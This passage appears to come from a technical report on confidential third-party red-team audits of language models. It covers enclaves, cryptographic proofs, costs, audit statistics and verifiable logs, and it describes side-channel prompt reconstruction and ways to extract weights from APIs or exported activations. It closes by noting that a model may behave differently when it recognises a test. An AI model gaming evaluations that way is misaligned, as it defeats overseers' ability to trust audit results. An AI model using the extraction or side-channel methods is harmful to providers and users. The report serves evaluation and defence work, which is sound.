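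In *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the provider combines the experts' weights before using them. The provider receives an encrypted list with a 1 for the chosen expert and a 0 for each of the others. It multiplies each expert's weights by the matching entry and adds up the results. If two experts have the weights 5 and 8 and the encrypted list is (0, 1), the sum is an encrypted 8. The provider has handled both experts in the same way and doesn't know which one it is using. This method made the computation 1.3 to 3.8 times as fast as the best earlier protocols and cut communication by a factor of 1.8 to 7.1. The computation still took 15.2 times as long for a model 63 times larger.

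An enclave keeps the model's choice of experts in protected memory. But a very large model may spread its experts across different GPUs, and Nuriyev and Kulp point out that an observer might then be able to infer the choice just by seeing which GPU is busy. They suggest balancing the work among experts, adding dummy calculations or making the router slightly random, but they have not measured the overhead. Random routing would be a poor choice for an audit because it would also change the model being tested.

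Models without experts can leak in a similar way. Some serving software saves time by skipping neurons (the small units within a layer) that contribute nothing to the current token. Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, attacked such software in an Intel enclave by repeatedly blocking pages of its memory and noting when the enclave tried to use them. By watching 100 neurons in the first layer, they reconstructed prompts and replies almost perfectly while slowing the model by no more than 7.2%.

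This attack requires a copy of the model's main weights, which the provider always has. It works on software that runs the model on ordinary processors. The two sides can prevent it by agreeing not to skip neurons, though skipping them saved 32% of the computation for one older model.

Other shortcuts may leak information too. *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a May 2026 survey, found no systematic study of several features specific to language models in enclaves, including the cache of earlier tokens. The safest choice for an audit is simple serving software that does the same work regardless of the text, even if it is slower.

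### What does it cost to hide the pattern?

The usual defences made only a modest difference when McDonald and Bar Or tested three of them on versions of GPT-4o-mini, a model that was especially hard to protect. Adding random text to each packet lowered the best score for detecting questions about money laundering from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%, though grouping worked much better for most other models. Inserting fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI have since added defences, but Zhang and colleagues found that only one of the seven common set-ups they examined was fully protected.

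These defences are weak partly because each hides only part of the traffic pattern. Pouryousef and colleagues could identify an agent team's task more than half the time without using message sizes. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) describes how attackers defeated earlier defences for web browsing by using timing when a defence hid sizes, and sizes when it added random delays.

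Stronger defences send data at a constant rate, whatever the user is doing. According to *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026), some of these more than double the traffic, and one called Tamaraw makes pages load 78% more slowly on the anonymous browsing network Tor. The extra traffic and delay are a problem for a service with millions of users who want to see replies at once.

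An audit can use much more protection because it sends so little text. Suppose every message is padded with blank space to exactly 16 kilobytes. With four replies per conversation, the reference campaign has 80,000 messages, or about 1.3 gigabytes in total. The enclave can send each reply in one piece, exactly ten seconds after it receives the prompt, provided the model always finishes within that time. Someone who writes a prompt every 80 seconds would barely notice the delay.

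The operator can still see when the auditor sends each prompt. To hide this, the auditor's software could send a prompt every 80 seconds, using a dummy whenever the auditor has nothing ready. If half the prompts are dummies, the model does twice as much computation. The enclave has to answer the dummies properly, because the operator could otherwise see that the GPU was idle. With homomorphic encryption, where a 50-token reply takes more than an hour, dummies would take far too much computation.

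Padding doesn't help against an operator who watches the enclave's memory. For example, an attack by Hornetz and colleagues reconstructs prompts while the processor splits them into tokens. This step looks up pieces of the prompt in a table. Lee and colleagues found that a standard way to disguise the lookups roughly tripled the wait for the first token of a reply. Their own method keeps several shuffled copies of the table and reshuffles them in the background. For long prompts, it added no delay on three of the four models they tested. For prompts of 2,000 words, the wait roughly doubled, but only to about a quarter of a second.

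### How much of the model is in its replies?

Auditors can learn about a model's internal structure without seeing inside it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted the entire last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through the public API for under $20. They estimated that doing the same to GPT-3.5-turbo would cost less than $2,000.

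The attack works because a model's final step turns a fairly short list of numbers, its hidden state, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers and the vocabulary has five tokens. Every list of five scores is then a mixture of the same two basic lists. Two suitable queries give the attacker two lists of scores, and any further list is a combination of those two, which shows that the hidden state has two numbers. The two lists also reveal the last layer, up to a change of coordinates. The hidden states of ada and babbage had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers.

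The attack needed an API that showed the probabilities of all tokens, or one that let customers raise or lower a chosen token's score. With the second kind of API, an attacker can work out the hidden scores by finding how much a token's score must change before the model picks a different token. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* reports that Google and OpenAI then added defences that block the attack or make it more expensive. An audit that gives the auditor full probabilities would remove this protection.

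The amount of data that leaves the enclave limits how much of the model an auditor could copy. If a token carries at most 17.6 bits, the 2 million tokens the model writes in the reference campaign carry at most 35 million bits, or 4.4 megabytes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a terabyte. Even if every reply contained only encoded weights, copying the whole model would take about 227,000 such campaigns.

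Exporting the model's internal activity gives away far more data than the questions and answers do. In a model with 8,192 activations per layer, one layer produces 16 kilobytes per token at 16 bits per activation. The table gives the totals for the 2 million tokens.

| What leaves the enclave | Size per token | Total for the reference campaign |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the replies | 17.6 bits | 4.4 megabytes |
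| One detector score | 16 bits | 4 megabytes |
| Activations from one layer | 16 kilobytes | 33 gigabytes |
| Scores for the whole vocabulary | 402 kilobytes | 804 gigabytes |
| Activations from 80 layers | 1.3 megabytes | 2.6 terabytes |

### Why a small volume can still matter

The totals limit how much an auditor could copy, but a few bytes can contain an important secret. The size of ada's hidden state fits into 11 bits, and a description of an unusual training method might fit on one page. The totals can also overstate how much information the answers contain. Anyone could recalculate the 804 gigabytes of vocabulary scores, apart from rounding, from 33 gigabytes of final hidden states and a last layer of about 3.3 gigabytes.

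Someone can copy a model's behaviour without its weights leaving the enclave by training their own model to imitate its replies, which is called distillation. They can start from a good open model that already has language skills and factual knowledge, so it only has to learn where the other model differs. Ten thousand conversations can't convey all of a leading model's knowledge, but they might be enough to copy its style or a narrow skill, especially if they include its chain of thought.

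*Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes copying a simpler kind of model, the commercial embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers trained open models to produce the same lists as models from OpenAI and Cohere, for less than $300. Cohere's model was easier to copy, probably because it was closely related to the open model they started from. An audit that exports activations would also give the auditor lists of numbers like these, taken from inside the model.

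In some cases the auditor could recover weights without training a copy. Many steps within a layer multiply a list of activations by a table of weights. If an auditor has the activations from just before and just after such a step, each token gives a set of equations for the unknown weights. With 8,192 activations on each side, 8,192 sufficiently different tokens are enough to solve for the whole table, apart from rounding errors. The model writes that many tokens across 41 of the reference campaign's conversations. Providers should therefore be much more careful about exporting activations from both sides of a step than from one place.

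Ordinary red-team replies are less useful to someone trying to copy the model. Many are refusals or answers to strange questions, and if the model is already sold through an API, anyone can buy better material that way. The risk is greater for internal models, which have no public API.

### What rules could limit what the auditor receives?

Tlaie and Farrell propose combining technical safeguards with contracts and physical security. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* adds a controlled pipeline for everything that leaves the enclave. Such a pipeline could use several rules, but adaptive auditors make each one harder to apply.

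A quota is the easiest limit to enforce, because a simple program can count bytes, and it should apply to the whole session. Suppose the enclave allows a total of 2 million detector scores, one for each token the model writes. An auditor could get a token's complete list of activations by applying 8,192 detectors to it, each reading a different activation. But the quota would run out after 244 such lists, far fewer than the 8,192 needed to solve for a table of weights. With only a per-query limit, the auditor could keep querying until it had all 8,192.

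Rounding reduces the information in each answer, but an adaptive auditor can recover much of the lost precision by asking repeatedly. Suppose a detector's score lies between 0 and 1, and the enclave reveals only whether the score is above a threshold the auditor chooses. The auditor can start at 0.5 and then pick the middle of the remaining range each time. Ten answers locate the score to within about a thousandth. An auditor who had to fix all the thresholds in advance would need 1,023 of them for the same precision. Rounding therefore works best with a limit on how often the auditor can measure the same score.

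The provider could also review each result before release, much as both sides approved all the code in the 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2. This would slow an adaptive session and show the provider what the auditor was finding. Even raw activations would reveal the prompts, since earlier work cited by Jo and colleagues reconstructed text from them. It would be better for an agreed program inside the enclave to check the results, and for people at the provider to review only what the auditor wants to publish.

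The auditor also learns about the model's architecture, because it has to know which layers exist to ask for measurements. *Double Blind Evals*, which describes the Gemini test, lists hiding the architecture as one of the next steps. An interface could, for example, let the auditor ask for measurements "halfway through the model" without revealing the number of layers.

### Can differential privacy protect the weights?

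Differential privacy adds random noise to answers about a dataset, so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's record is in it. Formally, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be the procedure that produces the noisy answer. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

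With a small ε, any answer is almost equally likely with or without the record. The number δ, usually tiny, allows for rare exceptions.

The guarantee weakens with each answer but doesn't depend on how the auditor chooses the questions, so it covers adaptive sessions. In the simplest calculation, k answers with the same ε have a total of kε. There is a better bound for large k. For any small number δ′ > 0, the k answers together are differentially private with

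ε<sub>total</sub> = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e<sup>ε</sup> − 1)

and a total δ of kδ + δ′. With one answer for each of the 10,000 conversations, ε = 0.01 and δ′ = one in a million, the simple total is 100 and the better one is about 6.3. With one answer for each of the 2 million tokens, even the better total is about 275, which is no protection at all. To bring it back to 6.3, the enclave would have to lower ε to about 0.0007 and add roughly 14 times as much noise to each answer.

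The more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as a record when the secret is a model. If each weight is a record, differential privacy hides whether one weight is 0.3 or 0.4. But providers want to protect the model's overall abilities and design, which depend on billions of weights, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of records it has to hide together.

If the whole model is one record, the guarantee covers everything the provider wants to protect, but it defeats the purpose of the audit because the results must be almost equally likely whichever model is in the enclave. Suppose δ = 0 and a test wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time. With ε = 0.1, it could flag a dangerous model at most 5.5% of the time, since 0.05 × e<sup>0.1</sup> is about 0.055. With ε = 3, it could flag the dangerous model up to 95% of the time, but the noise would protect the model little more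 than limiting the output to a single yes or no.

Differential privacy is more useful for secrets that consist of separate records. If an auditor measures how a model behaves on real users' chats, noise can protect each user. It can also protect people in the training data when the auditor asks for statistics about that data. The NetShaper system applies differential privacy to the sizes and timing of network traffic, which could help hide the auditor's prompts from the provider. For the weights, a strict quota on the whole session gives the provider a limit that is easier to understand and check.

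## What would a campaign cost, and are contracts or on-site access enough?

Running the reference campaign in an enclave would add only minutes of computing, and proving every conversation with zero-knowledge proofs would take about a day. Secure computation would take years on one machine, even with a much smaller model. People also have to write the prompts and agree on what may run. Many auditors don't use cryptography and instead rely on a contract or work at the provider's offices. Both already allow adaptive testing, but the auditor has to trust the provider's promises and its security.

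### Computing time

Running the campaign without proofs would cost about a dollar. According to Pogorelec, FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as running Llama 4 Maverick normally. FlashProve proves 111 tokens per second on one H100, so normal running must process about 8,000 per second on each GPU. At that speed, the campaign's 10.24 million tokens take 21 minutes of GPU time. All dollar figures here assume that a GPU rents for $3 an hour.

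An enclave that slows the model by 5 to 7% would add about a minute. The 35% slowdown that Schambach and colleagues measured with large batches would add seven or eight minutes. Recording the model's internal activity would add more time. In Tinfoil's test, software that records this activity took almost five times as long inside an enclave as normal software took outside one. At that rate, the campaign would take about 1.7 hours of GPU time.

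For zero-knowledge proofs of every conversation, the calculation is

10,240,000 tokens ÷ 111 tokens per second ≈ 92,000 seconds ≈ 26 hours

on one H100, or about $77. Proving 300 randomly chosen conversations would take 46 minutes. Both figures assume full batches and one proof for each finished conversation, using the looser setting that checks whole replies. At the speed Razzaq gives for single requests, the full campaign would take almost seven days and the 300 spot checks about five hours.

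An adaptive auditor may want a proof after every reply. With four replies per conversation, each proof would have to cover the earlier turns again, which would raise the total from 26 to about 64 hours. FlashProve's default setting, which proves one output token at a time, would take about 190 days. The 10,000 proofs would come to 188 gigabytes, and the auditor could check them in about two and a half hours on a processor that handles 24 at once, at 21 seconds each.

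MPC would take much longer. At PUMA's 2023 speed of five minutes per token, generating the model's 2 million tokens would have taken 19 years. If Ma and colleagues' improvement with FuseFSS carries over to models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, two GPUs could now do it in one to two years. But that estimate leaves out the keys that a third party has to prepare. Each token uses up roughly 200 to 340 gigabytes of keys, and sending them all over the 9.4-gigabit network that Das and colleagues assume would take 10 to 18 years. PUMA needs no such keys, and the review lists it at 164 seconds per token after the first, or about ten years in total.

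With FHE, Cachemir would take about six years on one GPU by its own figures, or 31 years at the speed its developers measured in a later test. Processing the prompts would add about 70 days at the speed You et al. report for TurboFHE on one H100, if processing time is proportional to text length.

The table puts these estimates side by side. The waiting times are for a reply of 50 tokens.

| Method | Model behind the estimate | Machine time for the campaign | Wait for one reply | What it protects |
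|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 21 GPU-minutes | Seconds | Weights, if the auditor uses an API |
| Enclave | Maverick, with slowdowns measured on other models | 22 to 29 GPU-minutes | Seconds | Prompts and weights, if the hardware holds |
| Enclave with internal measurements | Maverick, with a slowdown measured on another model | 1.7 GPU-hours | About five times the normal wait | The same, except for the activity it exports |
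| Zero-knowledge proof of every conversation | Maverick, converted to whole numbers | 26 GPU-hours | Seconds, then about a minute for a proof | Weights and the identity of the model, but not prompts |
| 300 zero-knowledge spot checks | The same | 46 GPU-minutes, plus the ordinary run | The same | The same, for the replies checked |
| MPC with FuseFSS | 7 to 13 billion parameters | One to two years on two GPUs, without the keys | 13 to 26 minutes | Prompts and weights, if both sides follow the protocol |
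| FHE with Cachemir | Llama 3 8B | 6 to 31 years on one GPU | 80 minutes to 7 hours | Prompts; weights only with extra noise |

The rows also differ in model size and text length. Maverick has about 50 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, although it uses only 17 billion of them for each token. Ma and colleagues tested FuseFSS on texts of 128 tokens, an eighth the length of a conversation in the reference campaign. Cachemir's figure is for conversations that grow to 512 tokens. Longer texts and larger models would make the figures in the last two rows worse. FlashProve can't handle conversations longer than those in the campaign.

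### Waiting time

The 10,000 conversations are separate, so 1,000 GPUs running Cachemir could finish them in a little over two days, though each reply would take just as long. The campaign would still use about 54,000 GPU-hours and cost about $160,000, which is expensive but possible for a model with 8 billion parameters. If the cost grew in proportion to the model's size, testing a trillion-parameter model would cost about $20 million.

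A search program could run some of its queries in parallel. With ten GPUs, it could try all the options in each of the medication search's three stages at once and finish in about four hours, plus the time to process the prompts. A person who sent the same 25 prompts one after another would wait 33 hours. Some searches can't be divided this way because each query depends on the previous reply. The successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 took at least 1,560 queries each, and if those had to be sent one at a time, 1,560 replies from Cachemir would take almost three months.

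Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs both leave the wait short enough for a person to work normally.

### The cost of people

Human testers working at the pace of the DEF CON event would need about 1,070 hours for the campaign. At $100 an hour, their time would cost $107,000, more than a thousand times the cost of proving every conversation.

The hardware also sits idle for most of the time that human testers occupy it. If 27 people shared an eight-GPU machine for a 40-hour week, they would occupy 320 GPU-hours, at a cost of $960, but the model would use only 21 minutes of GPU time. One person working alone for half a year would occupy about 8,600 GPU-hours, at a cost of almost $26,000. The auditor should therefore have several people share an enclave, or let a program use it overnight.

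Both sides have to spend time approving code, especially at level 4, where every new measurement may need another review. At the pace of OpenMined's rehearsal with GPT-2, 20 new measurements would take nine hours, with staff from every organisation on the call. Reviews would probably take longer with a valuable model, and the two sides would also have to pay lawyers to negotiate the terms. Nobody has published figures for the staff time and legal fees of a real audit.

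### The case for contracts and on-site access

An auditor with ordinary API access can already work at level 3. The auditor can test the full-sized model at normal speed, without converting the model to whole numbers or replacing parts of it with approximations. A zero-retention contract adds the provider's promise not to keep the prompts or replies.

Vetted staff at the provider's premises can reach level 4. The provider can let them run new code next to the weights because it controls the building and the machines and can check what they take out. METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic shows that a provider will let an outsider probe its internal systems in this way. Government evaluators can have similar access. They often have security clearances and face legal penalties for leaks, which makes them well suited to tests involving classified information about weapons.

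Contracts can also cover things that encryption can't, since a provider could promise to let the auditor publish its findings, or not to withdraw after a bad result. Many adaptive prompts need less secrecy than a benchmark does, since the auditor may never use them again. For an auditor who wants to find failures and help the provider fix them, a good contract may be enough.

A contract could specify which model has to answer, too. Zhou and colleagues give a definition that would serve. Let M\*(x) be the distribution of replies that the agreed model gives to a prompt x, and S(x) the distribution that the service actually returns. The service keeps its promise if

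D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

for every prompt in the agreed workload, where D measures the difference between the distributions and ε is the largest difference allowed. The definition also requires the provider to charge the published price. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none covers this promise from the customer's side. The auditor would therefore have to negotiate the clause itself.

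The main weakness of all these promises is that an auditor usually can't tell when someone breaks them. Even auditors working on the provider's premises type their prompts into machines it controls, and so do government evaluators unless they receive the model. A contract also can't stop a thief who has broken into the provider's systems.

### The canary tests of November 2026

Researchers at the security company Dragos tested such promises from outside by sending two million prompts to AI services (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). The prompts contained canary tokens, which are bait that reveals when someone uses it. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), each prompt had a unique web address and a fake key to an empty Amazon cloud account. If anyone opened the address or tried the key, the researchers could tell which prompt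 it came from.

At least three providers showed signs of theft, and all three learned of it from the researchers. The fuller Chinese account, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), reports that thieves took everything the researchers sent to one provider during several short periods and tried some of the stolen keys within hours. At the other two, the stolen prompts included some marked for zero retention. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the explanation that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside".

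Prompts have also leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace that passes each request to the cheapest seller, some sellers logged their customers' prompts and tried to use what they found. An unnamed Chinese AI lab's systems collected web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its model, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection.

The Chinese developer MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some requests, including zero-retention ones, and automatically opened some of those addresses. MiniMax switched this off for the affected traffic and deleted the addresses from its logs. It found no sign that outsiders had received prompts or replies, apart from the addresses it had opened. Such exceptions are a particular concern for red-teamers, because their prompts are designed to look dangerous and security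 monitoring is therefore likely to flag them.

OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, removed three of them and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 model endpoints. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers to treat confidential information sent to three of those models as exposed and to cancel any leaked passwords, which an auditor can't do with a leaked prompt.

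These results don't show that the leading AI companies break their contracts with auditors. The three removed providers were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala, according to Miller. Requests sent through OpenRouter can also pass through several companies, each of which can read them, so an auditor who deals directly with the provider takes a smaller risk. The tests also reflect poorly on enclaves. Miller says enclave-based providers carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, yet one of the three removed companies, Phala, sells only enclave-based services, though its breached server was not using enclave protection.

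The tests show that a company can break a zero-retention promise without knowing it. They could also have missed a lot, because the bait reveals a reader only if the reader uses it. Someone who copied the prompts or trained a model on them would have gone unnoticed.

Detection makes a contract more useful. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of its traffic, and according to Miller this stopped after 11 November. OpenRouter is now adapting the researchers' method for continuous testing. An auditor could do the same by adding decoy prompts that contain fake keys to its campaign. The decoys should be separate from the real questions, because a cloud key in a question about cold remedies might change the model's answer.

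### Combining the methods

An auditor could use an enclave for the session and then ask for zero-knowledge proofs of some replies. The enclave would keep the prompts secret and the conversation fast. The proofs would confirm that the committed weights produced those replies, even if someone had forged the enclave's attestation. For the reference campaign, the enclave and 300 spot checks would take a little over an hour of GPU time in total.

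Nobody appears to have published a test of this combination, and it has practical difficulties. The software that makes the proofs has to read the prompts, so it would have to run in an enclave too. FlashProve's prover needs one GPU and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory, and it moves the model's weights to the GPU one layer at a time, which is slower in an enclave. Maverick's weights are about 200 gigabytes in the 4-bit form used for FlashProve. At the speeds Yin and Wang measured on a newer GPU, moving them once would take 18 seconds in an enclave instead of 4.

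A second difficulty is that FlashProve's proofs cover a whole-number version of the model, while the session would normally use the floating-point version, so an honest reply might fail a strict check. The auditor could repeat its most important conversations on the whole-number version and ask for proofs of those. This would give good evidence of a failure that appeared in both versions, but wouldn't help with one that appeared only in the floating-point version.

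Random spot checks would catch more cheating in an enclave than with an ordinary API. A provider that can't read the prompts doesn't know which reply would embarrass it, so it would have to falsify many at random. But a provider that has broken into the enclave can read the prompts and change a single important reply. The auditor would therefore still need proofs of the replies that guided the search, although those proofs can't make the prompts secret again.

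*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) uses methods that hide the prompt, such as MPC and FHE, to reduce the overhead of verifying the reply. The protocols work with either method, although each allows different attacks. An auditor would still face the long waits of MPC or FHE.

Auditors who don't mind showing the provider their prompts could add zero-knowledge proofs to API access under a contract. The proofs would let them check whether the provider is complying with the clause about which model answers.

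The auditor can also divide the prompts by how much harm a leak would do. It could send reusable test questions and dangerous material to the enclave, and send improvised questions about cold remedies through the API under a contract. Enclave sessions may become easier to arrange, since Miller reports that OpenAI is testing private inference and that both OpenAI and Anthropic have published designs for it.

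## What can an outsider conclude from the result?

Suppose a pharmacist working for the auditor gets the hidden model to recommend a double dose of a painkiller. The finding is equally valid whether the pharmacist planned the question, found it by luck or reached it after 400 failed attempts, as long as the reply came from the model being audited. If the pharmacist makes 10,000 attempts and finds nothing, the model may be safe, or the pharmacist may have asked the wrong questions.

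If a zero-knowledge proof or an enclave's signature ties a transcript to the committed weights, the provider can't easily dismiss the transcript as a forgery or say that it came from another version, as it could with a screenshot of an API reply. But one transcript shows only that a failure is possible, not how often users would encounter it.

### What does a clean result mean?

In a fixed test, the auditor can draw n prompts at random from a defined kind, such as patients' questions about painkillers. If the model fails on a share p of all such prompts, the chance that all n replies are safe is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. As with spot checks of proofs, this falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. An auditor who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate for that kind of prompt is below 3/n. With 10,000 prompts, the limit is 0.03%, which would still allow up to 300 dangerous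 answers a day if users sent a million such questions daily.

The prompts have to be independent. If the 10,000 prompts are 20 rewordings each of 500 questions, and the model treats all rewordings of a question alike, the auditor has in effect tested only 500 prompts and the limit rises to 0.6%.

The rule doesn't work for prompts the auditor chose after reading replies, because they aren't a random sample of any kind of prompt. An auditor might use 9,000 conversations to follow up one odd reply in English and never try Khmer. The failures an adaptive search finds also don't show how often ordinary users would encounter failures. Sheoran and Hao's free attacker usually got an unsafe reply from GPT-4.1-mini, but patients don't normally try to get bad advice.

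An auditor who uses a search program can apply the same statistics to whole runs. Suppose the reference campaign consists of ten runs of 1,000 conversations, each with fresh random choices and no information from the others. If all ten find nothing, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most 26% of such runs would find a failure. This bound is much weaker than 0.03%, but it is some evidence of how well the model resists a determined search. A better program could still find a failure on its first run.

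### What goes wrong when the questions depend on the answers?

Statisticians have studied a similar problem with datasets. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) explains that the usual guarantees assume the analyst chose every question before seeing the data. For m questions fixed in advance, the amount of data needed grows only with log m. If each question can depend on earlier answers, and the analyst computes every answer directly from the same data, the amount needed can grow in proportion to m. Going from 10 questions to 1,000 would then take 100 times as much data, instead of three times as much.

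Kaggle, which runs data-analysis competitions, lets entrants submit models repeatedly and see each one's score on a hidden test set. At the end, Kaggle scores the best entries on a second set that nobody has used. Comparing the two scores often shows that entrants had fitted their models to the first set.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect with random data. They generated records of 10,000 random numbers each and gave every record a random label, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. They used half the records for training and held out the other half for testing. They then simulated an analyst who looked for numbers that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined the 500 strongest into one predictor. Its measured accuracy on the held-out half was over 63%,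 because the analyst had already used that half to choose the numbers.

A red-teamer can make the same mistake when looking for the most effective wording. Suppose they try ten wordings on 100 random questions each, and every wording has a true unsafe-answer rate of 20%. By chance, the highest measured rate will be about 26% on average, so reporting it would exaggerate the danger. A provider that tested ten safety filters, each with the same true rate of 20%, and reported the best result would claim about 14%.

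### Keeping some questions in reserve

The standard remedy is to confirm the result on fresh data. For a red-team exercise, this could work as follows:

1. Before the search, the auditor draws a random sample of questions, sets it aside and publishes a commitment to it.
2. The auditor searches for failures using other questions.
3. The auditor settles on one attack, such as a particular wording in a particular language, and commits to it.
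4. The auditor applies the attack once to the reserved questions and reports the result, whatever it is.

CAISI did something similar when it tested its new hijacking attacks on tasks it had set aside during development. A reserve of 300 questions is enough to measure a failure rate of 30% to within about five percentage points. If the search found no promising attack, the auditor could send the reserved questions unaltered. No failures among 300 would put the rate for such questions below 1%, but the auditor would learn little about deliberate attacks.

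An auditor who wants to confirm several attacks would normally need a new reserve for each, which is expensive if experts have to write the questions. Dwork and colleagues (2015) introduced Thresholdout, a method for using the same reserve many times. It compares each result on the practice data with the result on the reserve. If the two are close, it reveals only that they are close. Otherwise, it gives the reserve's result with random noise added. The method can handle a huge number of comparisons, but only a limited number of large disagreements. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a simpler rule, under which the analyst explores one dataset freely and then gets only yes-or-no answers from the reserve.

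These methods work because short answers reveal little about the reserve. If the auditor has received k bits from it, there are at most 2<sup>k</sup> different sets of answers that could have influenced the next attack. In the worst case, the chance of a wrong conclusion is therefore 2<sup>k</sup> times as large as for a fixed test. To keep 95% confidence when the next test finds no failures, the auditor has to raise the limit on the failure rate from 3/n to

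(3 + 0.69k)/n.

After ten yes-or-no answers, the limit is about 10/n, or 1% with 1,000 reserved questions. If the auditor had instead read a 24,000-bit page about the earlier results, the formula would give no useful limit. An enclave could hold the reserved questions and release only the short answers, which would also protect the model.

### How can the public check a secret audit?

Public readers can't recount the failures if the prompts are secret, but they can have evidence that a second auditor counted the same transcripts. The enclave can keep a log in which each entry depends on the one before:

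h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub>, x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>, r<sub>i</sub>).

Here H is a hash function, x<sub>i</sub> is the prompt and y<sub>i</sub> is the reply. The random number r<sub>i</sub> prevents outsiders from testing guesses about the prompt. The auditor publishes the last hash with its report. Anyone who later changed, added or removed an entry would get a different final hash.

The auditor then gives the full log to a second auditor, who has to keep it confidential. The second auditor recomputes the hashes, checks the signatures or proofs that identify the model, and grades the replies again. If the log uses a tree of hashes instead of a chain, the first auditor can also reveal a single conversation out of 10,000, along with 14 hashes that prove it belongs to the log. The public still has to trust the second auditor, so neither the provider nor the first auditor should choose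 them.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar record for public agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications. For each application, an enclave signs a timestamped record linking separate hashes of the original document and the cleaned-up text the model read, a fingerprint of the model and scoring rules, and the model's assessment. An appeal board could use the record to check that the agency applied the declared rules, while applicants wouldn't learn enough to tailor their applications to the model. The hash of the cleaned-up text would help reveal whether someone had removed part of an application before the model read it. A red-team log should likewise record the exact text that reached the model, including anything the provider's software added.

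The second auditor may want to check the computation too. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a way to do this without putting the whole model in an enclave. The provider runs the model on ordinary machines, stores the values that pass between blocks of layers, and sends the client hashes of them. The client can later pick some blocks, and an enclave recomputes only those. An auditor could check a disputed reply this way after the session, as long as the provider still had the stored values. But the provider would see the prompts, as it does with zero-knowledge proofs.

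A complete log can show what happened in a session, but not whether the questions were good. Bicakci makes the same distinction for grants, where attestation can show that the declared model processed the declared text but not that its assessment was fair. The second auditor must therefore be an expert in both the subject and cryptography.

### Who decides which results to publish?

A provider can make an unsafe model look safe by commissioning several honest tests and publishing only the best. Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts. A test with 100 random prompts has a 37% chance of finding no failures. If the provider commissions five such tests, there is a 90% chance that at least one will find none. Proofs and attestations wouldn't reveal the selection, because the published test would be genuine.

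Auditors can be selective too. An auditor who wants attention could publish one alarming transcript and leave out thousands of safe replies, while one who hopes for more work from the provider could stop searching when the results start to look bad.

Scientists try to prevent this by preregistering their studies, which means publishing the plan for collecting and analysing data before they start. An adaptive auditor can't list its prompts in advance, but it can register the cryptographic commitment to the model, the number of conversations, the scoring rules and which results it will publish. The enclave's software could require this entry to appear in a public log before a session starts. Readers would then notice if a session had no published result, even if the provider had used its right to withdraw.

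Registration can't stop a provider from rehearsing privately and registering a session only when it expects to do well. It also doesn't help readers much if the two sides agree to publish very little. Google DeepMind and AVERI published no safety score after their double-blind test, so the public learned how they protected the prompts but not how safe the model was.

### Is the tested model the one people use?

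Even a thorough audit may not describe the product people use, because the provider can change it after the test. The provider can change the weights, for example by training the model further or compressing it, or keep the weights and change the system prompt, filters or tools. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) notes that one "model" can have many versions with different training, tools and safeguards.

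These changes can make the product safer or more dangerous than the version in the audit. Under the code, evaluators should have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. A filter might block a dangerous reply from that version before it reached a customer. But a model that was harmless in a chat might do damage once it could send emails or run programs. The code therefore also calls for companies to test models with tools and supporting software like those they expect customers to use.

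The table shows which differences the technical evidence can cover. This evidence helps only if the product people use provides the same kind of evidence as the audit. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* discussed this as a practical use for verifiable inference, which could let users check whether they are getting the version that outsiders evaluated or a modified one to which the results no longer apply.

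| What may differ | Proof against a commitment to the weights | Enclave attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Covered | Covered if the software records their fingerprint |
| System prompt | Covered if the provider reveals it or commits to it | Covered if the measurement includes it |
| Filters | Not covered | Covered if they run inside the enclave and the measurement includes their settings |
| Tools | Covers the model's response to a tool's output, but not whether the output was genuine | Covers software inside the enclave, but not outside websites or services |
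| Behaviour when the model recognises a test | Not covered | Not covered |

The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix, because a model that recognises tests can behave differently outside them, even with the same weights and software. Volkswagen's cars used the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so attestation would have given the same result in both places. A zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the model gave a safe answer in the test, but not that it would give a user the same answer.

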